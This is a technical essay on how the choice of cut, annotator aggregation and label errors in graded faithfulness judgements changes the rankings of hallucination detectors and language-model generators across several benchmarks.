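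On Ramprasad'24, which contains summaries of US bills and medical papers, the disagreement between ROC AUC and correlation almost disappears when Spearman replaces Pearson. Both correlations use the continuous labels, so binarising can't be the cause. Gemini is the clearest example, with the lowest ROC AUC of the 11 detectors (56.58 out of 100) but the highest Pearson correlation (0.54). InFusE's ROC AUC is 17.6 points higher than Gemini's and its Pearson correlation is 0.18 lower, and both gaps are probably larger than sampling error. But InFusE has the higher Spearman correlation, 0.41 to 0.33. Pearson gives a lot of weight to a few summaries with very low percentages, so Gemini's high Pearson correlation may come from giving those summaries low scores.

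The labels in this dataset are also unreliable. Cohen's kappa between the two experts who judged each domain (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.17 for the bills and 0.11 for the medical papers.

#### Five consistent summaries

LongEval is the only dataset where binary and continuous labels give different top-ranked detectors whichever correlation is used. InFusE has the best ROC AUC (96.53) but the worst Pearson correlation (0.72). Bespoke has the best Pearson correlation (0.94), with a ROC AUC of 90.13.

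The published scores suggest that only 5 of the 80 summaries passed the strict cut. That split would give 375 pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent summary, and because a tie earns half a point, ROC AUC would move in steps of 1/750. All 11 published ROC AUCs are multiples of 1/750. The balanced accuracies are all multiples of 1/150, which also fits this split.

InFusE therefore ranks about 362 of the 375 pairs correctly and Bespoke about 338. Each consistent summary appears in 75 pairs, so a single summary could account for the whole gap of 45.5 pairs between the best and worst of the 11 detectors. If the scores are roughly normal, a ROC AUC of 0.90 with 5 texts in one class and 75 in the other has a standard error of about 0.07. InFusE leads Bespoke by 0.064, which is no evidence that InFusE is better.

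The continuous labels do separate the two detectors. If the summaries are treated as independent, the gap between 0.72 and 0.94 is about five standard errors. That estimate is somewhat generous, because LongEval combines stories and medical papers, and part of each correlation may come from differences between the two kinds of text. But Bespoke also leads on the stories alone (0.84 to 0.69) and on the papers alone (0.73 to 0.55).

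On LongEval, the continuous labels give good evidence that Bespoke is better at ranking these summaries, but the binary labels give almost no evidence about the order, so this is not quite a reversal. Zhong and Litman suggest that the specialised models give low scores to summaries with almost no consistent content but can't tell degrees of inconsistency apart. That would explain their low correlations, and the strict cut would hide the weakness by putting all 75 flawed summaries in one class.

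The damage comes from requiring every sentence to pass, not from binary labels themselves. When Zhong and Litman scored the detectors on individual sentences, each labelled as having an error or not, Bespoke led InFusE by 95.11 to 77.84 on LongEval. Those labels are also binary, but they still distinguish a summary with one bad sentence from a summary with ten.

#### Changes of rank without a change of label

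On DiverSumm, StructScore on MiniCheck ranks first by ROC AUC and by both correlations, so its lead looks stable across these measures. But the rankings are sensitive to pooling the dataset's government reports and scientific papers. Bespoke has a ROC AUC of 61.92 on the whole dataset, which puts it tenth, but 79.64 on the government reports alone and 74.79 on the scientific papers alone. InFusE does better on the whole dataset (87.15) than on either part (80.41 and 71.33).

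This can happen because the combined figure also compares summaries across the two parts, such as a flawed summary of a government report with a sound summary of a paper. Summaries of government reports average 15 sentences and summaries of papers average 6, so the government report summaries are more likely to fail under the strict rule. A detector that tends to give longer summaries worse scores gains from these comparisons, and one that does the opposite loses. Bespoke ranks third of the 11 on the government reports alone but drops seven places when the two parts are combined, although the labels and the measure stay the same.

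Balanced accuracy gives yet another ranking. Its rank correlations with ROC AUC across the 11 detectors are 0.45, 0.41, −0.02 and 0.50 on the four datasets in the table's order, and none is statistically significant. Both measures use the same binary labels, so the disagreement must come from the decision threshold. Zhong and Litman average a detector's sentence scores and set the threshold at 0.5, whereas one bad sentence is enough for a summary to be labelled as failing. A perfect detector could give a 15-sentence summary with one error an average score of about 0.93, well above the threshold, so the summary would pass.

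This probably explains why MiniCheck-FT5 has a ROC AUC of 88.05 on DiverSumm but a balanced accuracy of 55.27, barely better than guessing. AlignScore has a lower ROC AUC, 84.59, but the highest balanced accuracy, 74.00. A reader who compared only balanced accuracy with Pearson correlation might blame the binary label for a disagreement that is largely due to a badly placed threshold.

UniSumEval provides the best evidence that binarising the labels can leave a ranking largely unchanged. It is the largest of the four datasets, and Gemini comes first by ROC AUC and by both correlations. Within each of its five domains, the ROC AUC and Pearson rankings correlate with each other at 0.89 to 0.98.

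Even so, the top detector changes in two of those domains. On government reports, FineSurE has the best ROC AUC (77.73, against 72.84 for GPT-4o), but GPT-4o has the best Pearson correlation (0.54, against 0.41). On medical papers, Bespoke has the best ROC AUC and Gemini has the best Pearson correlation, by only 0.02. With about 190 summaries in each domain, neither change is convincing. But the top two of 11 detectors can easily swap even when the rank correlation is 0.9.

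### A full sweep on automatic grades

The studies above compare two kinds of label. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) moved a cut across the whole scale, but its grades came from a formula instead of people.

One study had GPT-3.5-turbo answer 11,322 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and graded each answer with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many words the answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. It computed the ROC AUC of six detectors at many cuts on this score. One detector is negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gave its exact wording a low probability. Another is semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Three more also measure disagreement between sampled answers, and the last asks the model how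 confident it is.

Negative log-likelihood ranks last among the detectors when the cut is below 0.2 and first when it is above 0.8. With this many questions, the standard error of a ROC AUC near 0.80 is only about 0.005, even if a fifth of the answers fall in the smaller class, so chance is unlikely to explain the change in rank.

One of the paper's sample answers suggests why the order changes. The model was asked what provoked the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador and answered "A soccer match". The reference answer is "a football match", so the model is right but matches only two of the three words. Its answer counts as correct at a cut of 0.5 and wrong at 0.8. Negative log-likelihood puts the answer at the 71st percentile of uncertainty and semantic entropy puts it at the 54th, so this example counts against negative log-likelihood at the 0.5 cut and in its favour at 0.8.

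More generally, with a high cut, an answer counts as correct only if it reproduces the reference almost word for word. This may favour detectors based on the probability of the exact wording over semantic entropy, which is designed to ignore wording. If so, the results of the sweep partly reflect a change in what the label measures, from loose correctness to phrasing. Raising the cut on human severity grades need not have this effect, because a competent annotator would give "soccer" and "football" the same grade.

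Most Rouge-L scores on TriviaQA are near 0 or 1, which should limit the effect of moving the cut. The results are also unstable on Meadow, a set of 1,000 COVID-19 papers for which models write titles, where the scores are spread over the middle of the scale. Huang and colleagues found similar inconsistency with other models, grading formulas and measures, including average precision. They propose rank-calibration error, which needs no cut and is explained in a later section. They didn't collect human judgements, citing their budget.

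*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that changing the source of the labels can change which detector ranks first. It tests six detectors on two language models' answers to three sets of questions, labelled once with Rouge-L at a cut of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The best detector changes in five of the six combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy ranks first in all six under the judge but in only one under Rouge-L.

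The largest swap is on 3,610 search questions answered by the model Mistral. eRank, a detector that uses the model's internal activations, leads semantic entropy by 0.925 to 0.836 under Rouge-L but trails it by 0.678 to 0.729 under the judge. Both gaps are several times the likely sampling error. Answer length may be responsible, since eRank correlates with length at 0.80 for this model, and Rouge-L gives long answers low scores even when they are right. On 200 answers that included many where Rouge-L and the judge conflicted, the judge agreed with people much more often than Rouge-L did. The reversal therefore comes from replacing a poor label with a better one, and is little evidence about where to cut a good label.

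### How many reversals does the evidence support?

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test this directly. None of those discussed here compares several detectors on the same texts, using the same measure, at different cuts of one set of human grades. Min and colleagues moved the cut, but for only one detector and with labels from language models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares two cuts on a score for matching citations to real papers, but it ranks generators rather than detectors.

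*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports ROC AUC separately for three levels of factual error, using several detectors based on a model's internal activations. Every detector does better on more severe errors, but the best detector depends on the subject. Two of them reach 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics, while a third leads on history with 0.75 and on counting with 0.65. These results measure how well each detector distinguishes errors of a given severity from correct answers. Predicting a ranking at a lenient cut would also require AUCs between mild and severe errors.

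On human grades, only the swap between BERTScore and maximum improbability in the SelfCheckGPT data looks larger than sampling error on both sides and has no obvious explanation in the choice of measure. It leaves the winner unchanged, and the missing passages could have contributed to it. The winner changes on LongEval and in two UniSumEval domains, but chance could explain at least one side of each change. The Ramprasad'24 result depends on using Pearson. The larger reversals reported by Huang and colleagues and in *The Illusion of Progress* are hard to attribute to chance, but they depend on word overlap.

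This isn't evidence that reversals are rare. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate detectors, treats a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together, and the two-detector example shows how much results can change when only the cut moves. A better test would rerun the detectors once and compute ROC AUC at each possible cut, with confidence intervals for the differences. This would need no new annotation, because Manakul and colleagues released their sentence grades, and all four datasets that Zhong and Litman used have labels for individual sentences or clauses, from which anyone can compute percentages.

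## On which side of the cut do minor, harmless and unclear errors belong?

Wherever the cut falls, a faultless summary is labelled acceptable and one that says the opposite of its source is labelled unacceptable. The choice of cut affects the cases in between, such as true details that are not in the source, loose paraphrases and half-true claims. A benchmark that counts these as errors measures something different from one that does not, even if both results are called hallucination rates.

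### Ten generators under three cuts

FaithBench shows the difference clearly because its annotators labelled two kinds of middle case separately. A "benign" hallucination goes beyond the source but is supported by common sense or general knowledge, and a reader would accept it, as when the source has "President Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden". A "questionable" case may not be a hallucination. An example is "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. "Unwanted" covers contradictions of the source and additions that nothing supports. Each summary gets the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it.

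The line between benign and unwanted isn't firm. In Bao and colleagues' published examples, a summary that calls *Finding Dory* a film counts as benign, although its source doesn't call it one. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries in February 2020, and the summary calls them cases of "the disease". That addition counts as unwanted, though most readers would know it to be true.

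The summaries are also unusually hard to judge. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on ten generators' summaries of the same passages, and kept the passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. This probably raised the number of middle cases, so the cut may matter less on ordinary summaries. The table gives the share of each generator's summaries that count as hallucinated, with ranks in brackets. The generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures illustrate the effect of the cut, not current performance.

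| Generator | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% (3) | 56% (3) | 67% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5) | 59% (4) | 66% (2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% (6) | 70% (6) | 80% (6) |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7) | 74% (7) | 79% (5) |
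| Mistral-7B | 69% (8) | 79% (9) | 85% (9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% (9) | 75% (8) | 84% (7) |
| Command-R | 74% (10) | 84% (10) | 93% (10) |

The first and last rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.82. Command-R is last under every cut, but GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo swap first place, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to seventh.

Some of this movement is noise. Bao and colleagues describe 66 passages, but the published percentages fit 61 summaries per generator. With 61 each, the difference between two generators has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, or five to six summaries, if their errors are independent. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, since all ten generators summarised the same passages. GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by three summaries under the lenient cut and trails it by two under the strict one, so the change in their order is not evidence that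 either generator is better under either cut.

Claude's fall is harder to attribute to chance. Claude has two fewer unwanted summaries than Gemini 1.5 Flash but 11 more that fail the strict cut, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. The main reason is that 13 of its summaries have "benign" as their worst label, compared with an average of 5.3 for the other nine generators. If every generator had the same 10% chance of producing such a summary, at least one of the ten would reach 13 about 6% of the time. So Claude probably did add more harmless material than the others.

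The order of the labels is also debatable. Bao and colleagues treat questionable as worse than benign, which makes sense if the scale measures how unwelcome an error is. If it measures faithfulness, the two labels should swap places, because a benign hallucination is clearly unfaithful and a questionable one may not be. No cut on the published scale separates the clearly unfaithful summaries from the rest. If unwanted and benign summaries were counted together, without the questionable ones, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo would tie at 32 each. That count is approximate, since a summary labelled questionable may also contain a benign hallucination.

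### Detector scores with and without the middle cases

In their own test of detectors, Bao and colleagues used the middle cut, counting unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as acceptable. The best of the 12 detectors, a GPT-4-Turbo prompt, had a balanced accuracy of only 57.7%. The selection of passages, which used five of the 12 detectors, explains part of this. If those five split three to two on a summary, only two or three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on it is either 40% or 60%.

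Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report higher scores on FaithBench after changing the labels. They gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported, then left out summaries labelled benign or questionable. The best existing detector, a prompt to o3-mini, reached 68.8%. Their method, FaithJudge, reached 84.0% with the same model. FaithJudge's prompt includes human annotations of nine other summaries of the same article, so it works only on articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

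Tamber and colleagues also report how often FaithJudge flagged the summaries they left out. It flagged 81% of unwanted summaries, 57% of questionable ones, 40% of benign ones and 13% of consistent ones. We can calculate its balanced accuracy under each cut from the underlying counts.

| Counted as unacceptable | Unacceptable summaries | Acceptable summaries | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
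| Unwanted | 396 | 354 | 76.7% |
| Unwanted and questionable | 463 | 287 | 78.2% |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | 547 | 203 | 79.4% |
| Unwanted, with middle cases left out | 396 | 203 | 84.0% |

The flags are identical in all four rows. Moving the cut changes the result by less than 3 points, while leaving out the middle cases adds between 5 and 7. FaithJudge flags about half of the middle cases, so many of them will count as detector errors whichever class they join. Leaving them out is reasonable for testing whether a detector can recognise clear errors. But they make up a fifth of the 750 summaries, and someone using the detector on similar material could not remove them first.

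The change of labels also makes it hard to compare the two studies. With what appears to be the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in the first and 62.5% in the second, while the detector HHEM-2.1-Open rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%. The second study also used more articles (75) and a different aggregation rule, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's gain came from dropping the middle cases.

### True additions to a short reference answer

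In question answering, the typical middle case is a correct answer with true details that the reference lacks, like the answer about *Middlemarch* that added George Eliot's real name. A rough scale for answers has three levels: correct with nothing added, correct with true additions, and false. Judging faithfulness to the reference means a strict cut that counts true additions as errors, while judging factual correctness means a lenient cut that accepts them. A binary label called "hallucination" could come from either cut.

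Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 300 questions from three datasets and collected answers from three small generators. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.81). Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. One instruction used the faithfulness criterion, and another used factual correctness and stated that true additions are allowed.

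The judge, GPT-5-mini, passed 29% of the answers under the first instruction and 56% under the second, close to the annotator's 55%. The number of correct answers it flagged fell from 255 to 58, but the number of false answers it missed rose from 15 to 66.

The second instruction was also longer and had a decision tree, which might have helped by itself, so Valjakka and colleagues tested each criterion in a short and a structured form. Changing the criterion raised GPT-5-mini's kappa with the annotator from 0.41 to 0.71 in the short form, and from 0.31 to 0.74 in the structured one. Adding structure to the factual-correctness instruction raised kappa by only 0.03, so the criterion accounted for nearly all of the gain.

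Judges also differed in how literally they applied the first instruction. Of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had passed, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. The share of answers that a benchmark counts as acceptable could therefore change greatly with a new judge, even if its written definition of hallucination stayed the same.

These comparisons don't show that the additions caused the flags. To test that, Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model reduce each one to its core answer, only by deleting words. For example, it cut a description of the magazine *Security Management* down to the sentence that names it. People then checked that each shortened version still gave the same answer to the question, which excluded two and left 138. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

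Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Removing the additions cleared 45 answers and caused four new flags. The 95% interval for the reduction is 21 to 38 percentage points, so the reduction is well established for this judge and these answers.

The experiment may understate the effect. People checked only whether the shortened answers kept the core answer, so some of the remaining 32 flags could be due to additions that the model failed to delete. Others may have a different cause, such as a core answer worded differently from the reference.

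All these flags count as false positives only because the human labels target factual correctness. A judge told to flag unsupported claims is right to flag a true addition. Using the resulting label as a measure of truth is a mistake, and it could also distort comparisons of detectors, though the study didn't test any. A detector that scores longer answers worse would look better against faithfulness labels than against factual-correctness labels, because long answers contain more additions.

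### TruthfulQA and the cut at 0.5

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) set an unusually explicit rule for middle cases in *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Evaluators gave each answer one of 13 descriptive labels. Each label had a truth score from 0 to 1, fixed before the evaluation, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as true.

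| Truth score | Labels | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | true fact; tautology; "no comment" | true |
| 0.9 | mostly true | true |
| 0.8 | true but hedged | true |
| 0.5 | subjective; no truth value | true |
| 0.49 | contradicts itself | false |
| 0.2 | sometimes true; false but hedged | false |
| 0.1 | mixed true and false; mostly untrue | false |
| 0.0 | false | false |

Most of the decisions here depend on the scores rather than the threshold. An answer that mixes truth and falsehood gets 0.1, so it would count as false at any threshold above that. Lin and colleagues suggest reading the score as the probability that the statement is true, but this doesn't fit mixed answers very well, because there is nothing uncertain about an answer that gives the right year for a computer's victory but names the wrong computer.

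The labels at 0.5 have the largest effect on the results. As an answer to "Why do veins appear blue?", "No" has no truth value, so it counts as true. This is consistent with the benchmark's definition of truthfulness, which requires only that an answer assert nothing false, but it gives nonsense the same label as a correct explanation.

| Generator | Average truth score | Counted as true | True and informative |
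|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B), "helpful" prompt | 0.586 | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3 (175B), "chat" prompt | 0.467 | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| UnifiedQA (60M) | 0.408 | 58.0% | 8.0% |

UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with only 60 million parameters, ties with the best version of GPT-3 on the binary measure, but its average score is 0.18 lower. It beats GPT-3 with the chat prompt by 10.5 points on the binary measure, but its average score is 0.06 lower. Both gaps in this second comparison are more than two standard errors, so the two measures do rank these generators in opposite orders.

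Answers that score 0.5 must account for much of it, because they are the only ones that gain as much as half a point when the scores become binary. Let $h$ be the share of UnifiedQA's answers that score exactly 0.5. Its other "true" answers make up $0.58 - h$ and gain at most 0.2 each, while "false" answers gain nothing. The total gain is 0.580 − 0.408 = 0.172, so

$$0.172 \le 0.5h + 0.2\,(0.58 - h), \qquad \text{which gives } h \ge 0.19$$

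At least 19% of UnifiedQA's answers are subjective or have no truth value. Moving the threshold just above 0.5 would lower its score from 58% to 39% or less. The separate measure of informativeness reveals the problem without moving the threshold, since only 8% of the model's answers are both true and informative.

Lin and colleagues accept that the threshold discards detail, but argue that it makes judgements more consistent. Two evaluators may disagree over whether an answer is "true", "mostly true" or "true but hedged", but all three labels lead to the same class. That argument works for labels well above the threshold, but not when one evaluator considers an answer true but hedged and another considers it mixed.

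TruthfulQA also used the binary labels to train a detector, GPT-judge, which matched the human labels on 88% to 96% of answers from the four sizes of GPT-3. It tended to misjudge hedged answers and answers that mix true and false statements. A detector can therefore be accurate overall but inaccurate on the answers whose labels depend most on the cut.

### Where does "half-true" go?

The fact-checking site PolitiFact rates public statements on a six-level scale: true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false and "pants on fire". *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) compiled about 12,800 of these ratings into LIAR, a dataset for testing fake-news detectors. The lowest level has 1,050 statements and each of the others has between 2,063 and 2,638, so "half true" makes up between 16% and 21% of the data.

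*TELLER* (2024), which describes a fake-news detector, uses LIAR with two classes. Its stated rule merges "true" and "mostly true" into one class, and "barely true", "false" and "pants on fire" into the other. The rule omits "half true", which suggests that those statements were dropped. However, the paper lists 12,757 statements across its training, validation and test sets, and at most about 10,700 would remain without the half-true ones. Either the half-true statements are in one of the two classes, or the listed sizes describe the data before those statements were removed.

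In LIAR, the share of statements labelled acceptable depends heavily on how "half true" is treated. If the five larger levels were equal in size, about 37% of statements would be acceptable with "half true" counted as false, 55% with it counted as true, and 45% with it left out. Anyone comparing a new detector with published LIAR results needs to know how the earlier study treated "half true".

A half-true statement fits neither class well. Suppose a minister correctly says that unemployment fell by two points this year but leaves out that it rose by five the year before. The statement is accurate but misleading. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis on fact-checking by non-experts, argues that a single scale doesn't easily capture the differences between imprecise, inaccurate and outright false statements. A "half true" label may therefore cover both statements that are accurate but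 selective and statements that get one of two facts wrong. A detector that checks figures would catch only the second kind.

### Which placement suits which use?

The case for counting true additions as errors is strongest when readers want to know what a particular source contains. If a witness never mentioned the colour of a car, a summary of the witness's statement shouldn't include it, even if the colour is right, because readers may think the witness said it. The same applies to minutes, medical notes and summaries of a company's own documents.

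Counting additions as errors also makes annotation simpler, because annotators can judge most cases from the source alone. Deciding that an addition is benign requires knowledge of the world, which varies between annotators and goes out of date. If a summary adds the name of "the current mayor", the addition may be true when the annotator checks it and false a year later. This is a good practical reason for the strict rule in *TRUE* that unsupported claims are unacceptable.

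Another argument is that true additions are a warning sign, since a generator that draws on its memory will sometimes remember wrongly. The FaithBench figures don't support this. Across the ten generators, the number of benign summaries correlates at −0.44 with the number of unwanted ones. However, a summary that contains both kinds of hallucination counts only as unwanted, which pushes the correlation down, and ten generators are too few to settle the question.

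Excusing true additions makes more sense when readers want a correct answer and don't care where it came from. A reference answer in a trivia dataset is one or two words long and isn't meant to list everything a good answer may contain, so penalising everything else rewards short answers over useful ones. Bao and colleagues note that users often value the knowledge and reasoning that a model adds. Excusing harmless additions also suits a tool that warns readers about errors, because people who see a warning over a harmless addition such as "Joe Biden" may start to ignore other warnings.

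Minor errors need a separate decision because they are false, so the arguments for excusing true additions don't apply to them. Reporting a 7 to 3 vote as 7 to 4 hardly matters to someone deciding whether to read the minutes, so a lenient cut suits that reader. A journalist who will print the figure needs a strict cut. FaithBench labels any contradiction of the source "unwanted", whatever its size, so it can't suit both readers.

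Unclear cases differ from minor and harmless errors because deciding how strictly to treat errors doesn't settle whether "almost 3 hours" is one. Counting unclear cases as errors makes sense when the goal is to find anything a person should check, since an unnecessary check does little harm. It's harder to defend when ranking generators, because a model would lose points for wording that some annotators consider accurate.

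## What if the grade records disagreement between annotators?

Suppose five people check a summary that gives a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes as "almost 3 hours". Three accept the wording and two object. Majority rule labels the summary acceptable, as it would if all five had accepted it. With one more objection, the summary would get the same label as one that all five rejected. The number of objections is a graded label from zero to five, and majority rule places the cut between two and three.

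Close votes are common. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition for hallucination detectors. For each of 4,000 machine-written translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions, five annotators answered yes or no to whether a reference text supported everything in it. The annotators split three to two on about 30% of the items.

### Mistakes and second readings

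Annotators may disagree because some of them made a mistake, such as misreading the source. In that case there is a right answer, and more annotators or a careful expert would probably find it. But a text can also have more than one reasonable reading. One SHROOM item depends on whether "cigarette" can mean anything rolled up and smoked or only tobacco, and Mickus and colleagues think speakers may legitimately differ. More annotators would measure that disagreement more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

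A rough calculation suggests that mistakes alone don't explain the SHROOM votes. If every item had a right answer and each annotator independently missed it with probability $e$, the share of three-to-two votes would be

$$10\,e^2(1-e)^2$$

An error rate of 10% would produce close votes on 8% of items, and it would take an error rate of 22% to reach 30%. The organisers reviewed 200 annotations, half of them from the five fastest annotators, and could reconstruct a sensible reason for every one. That makes a 22% error rate hard to believe, although someone looking for a reason can often find one for a mistake too. The formula also assumes that all items are equally hard, and a group of very hard items would produce more close votes at the same average error rate. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that a larger panel might have produced clearer majorities.

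Five votes are weak evidence about any single text. A text that 80% of readers would accept gets exactly three approvals out of five 20% of the time, and a text that only half would accept gets exactly three 31% of the time.

### Unanimity against majority

Unanimity, the rule behind the SummEval labels, puts the cut at the first objection. If three annotators each approve a text independently with probability $p$, then

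$$P(\text{unanimity passes it}) = p^3, \qquad P(\text{majority passes it}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

| Chance that each annotator approves | Unanimity of 3 | Majority of 3 | Unanimity of 5 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 97.2% | 59.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 78.4% | 16.8% | 83.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 21.6% | 0.2% | 16.3% |

Requiring every annotator to judge an item acceptable is a stricter rule when the panel is larger, so two datasets that both use it can have different shares of acceptable items only because one had more annotators per item.

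If the text in the first row is sound and the objections are slips, requiring all three annotators to accept it wrongly fails it 27% of the time. But annotators also overlook errors. If each has a 40% chance of missing a false date, a majority of three passes the flawed text 35% of the time, while unanimity passes it only 6% of the time. Unanimity therefore works better for errors that are hard to spot, provided annotators rarely object without cause. If the objectors have a different but reasonable reading of the text, neither rule gives a wrong label, because majority measures whether most of the panel accepts the text and unanimity measures whether anyone objects.

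All these figures assume that annotators vote independently. Annotators who misunderstand the guidelines in the same way will make the same errors, and a majority vote won't correct them.

### Mistakes concentrate near the cut

Similar arithmetic applies when annotators give grades. Suppose each text has a true accuracy somewhere on a five-point scale, the cut is at 3.5, and an annotator's impression differs from this value by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a grade.

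| Distance of the text from the cut | One annotator picks the wrong class | A majority of three does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 grades | 31% | 23% |
| 0.5 grades | 16% | 7% |
| 1 grade | 2.3% | 0.2% |

Adding two annotators nearly eliminates mistakes on texts a full grade from the cut, where a single annotator already makes few, but helps much less near the cut. If the texts are spread evenly from two grades below the cut to two grades above it, a quarter of them lie within half a grade of the cut, and these account for 79% of a single annotator's mistakes.

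The SHROOM results are consistent with this. The best detectors misclassified 15% to 19% of the items. Mickus and colleagues point out that a detector would do about that well if it got every item with a clear vote right and guessed on the items that split three to two. This isn't proof, because other patterns of error could give the same total.

Disagreement also limits how often the annotators themselves can match the majority labels. When they split three to two, only 60% of them agree with the label. Across the whole dataset, the average annotator can therefore match at most about 88% of the labels, even though each annotator's vote helped to set them. The best detector matched 84.7%.

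### What label errors do to ROC AUC

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out how wrong labels affect ROC AUC. Let $A$ be the ROC AUC a detector would have with perfect labels. Let $a$ be the share of texts labelled acceptable that really are acceptable, and $b$ the share of texts labelled unacceptable that really are unacceptable.

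Now draw one text from each labelled class. Both labels are right with probability $ab$, and then the detector ranks the pair correctly with probability $A$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The true order is then the reverse of the labelled one, so the detector appears to be right with probability $1-A$. In the remaining cases the two texts really belong to the same class, and if label errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, its ranking matches the labels half the time. Adding these up gives

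$$A_{\text{measured}} = ab\,A + (1-a)(1-b)(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\right]$$

which simplifies to

$$A_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a+b-1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Label errors of this kind pull every detector's ROC AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, an AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The detectors keep the same order as long as $a+b$ is greater than 1, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so showing that it isn't due to chance takes roughly 1.6 times as many texts. Santilli and colleagues call the estimate "unbiased" in their main text, which is true of the expected ranking but not of the AUC values.

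When one class is rare, annotators' mistakes can greatly lower a detector's measured ROC AUC, and the size of the drop depends heavily on how their judgements are combined. Suppose that 10% of texts contain an error that every annotator notices, and that each annotator also objects to 5% of the sound texts by mistake. A detector with a true ROC AUC of 0.90 would score 0.78 against one annotator's labels, 0.88 against the majority label of three annotators, and 0.68 if a text counted as acceptable only when all three accepted it. Under that last rule, more than half of the texts labelled "unacceptable" would be sound.

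#### Errors related to the detector's score

The formula requires that, among texts of the same true class, the detector's score is unrelated to whether the label is wrong. Mistakes near the cut break this condition, because a reasonable detector also gives those texts middling scores. Fortunately, such mistakes do less damage than the formula predicts. If accuracy, grades and scores are all normally distributed and the cut is at the median, the measured value is

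$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the detector's scores and the grades. Suppose that the grades correlate at 0.9 with true accuracy, which makes 14% of the binary labels wrong. A perfect detector would then score 0.94, whereas the formula for unrelated errors gives 0.86. The mislabelled texts are mostly ones that the detector itself places close to the boundary.

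Label errors are more harmful when they share a bias with one of the detectors. Suppose 10% of the texts labelled unacceptable are sound, but annotators rejected them because they were long and tiring to check. Detector X ignores length, while detector Y gives long texts worse scores.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks real errors as worse than texts labelled acceptable | 84% | 80% |
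| Ranks the long, sound texts as worse than texts labelled acceptable | 50% | 95% |
| Measured ROC AUC | 0.806 | 0.815 |

X is better at finding errors, but Y ranks higher. Collecting more texts with the same kind of labels would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect with automatic labels. They compared eight detectors using seven ways of labelling answers across four datasets and four generators. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language model's labels also matched human judgements better on 450 answers that four annotators had each checked.

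The algebra is the same for human labels. People may overlook false statements in fluent prose, for example, and a detector based on word probabilities may give fluent prose a low risk score. These shared errors would raise the detector's measured ROC AUC.

### Correcting part of TRUE

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* tested how much label errors had affected published comparisons, using 640 texts from four of the *TRUE* datasets. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled the texts. Where their combined answer differed from the original label, two experts judged the text without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

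| Dataset | Models disagreed with the original label | Experts overturned the original label |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (XSumFaith) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Some of the overturned labels were plain mistakes. One passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent". Others were probably harder to judge. Before their discussion, the experts agreed on only 76% of the texts they rechecked, and after it they agreed on 93%, so some of the changes may have replaced one reasonable reading with another.

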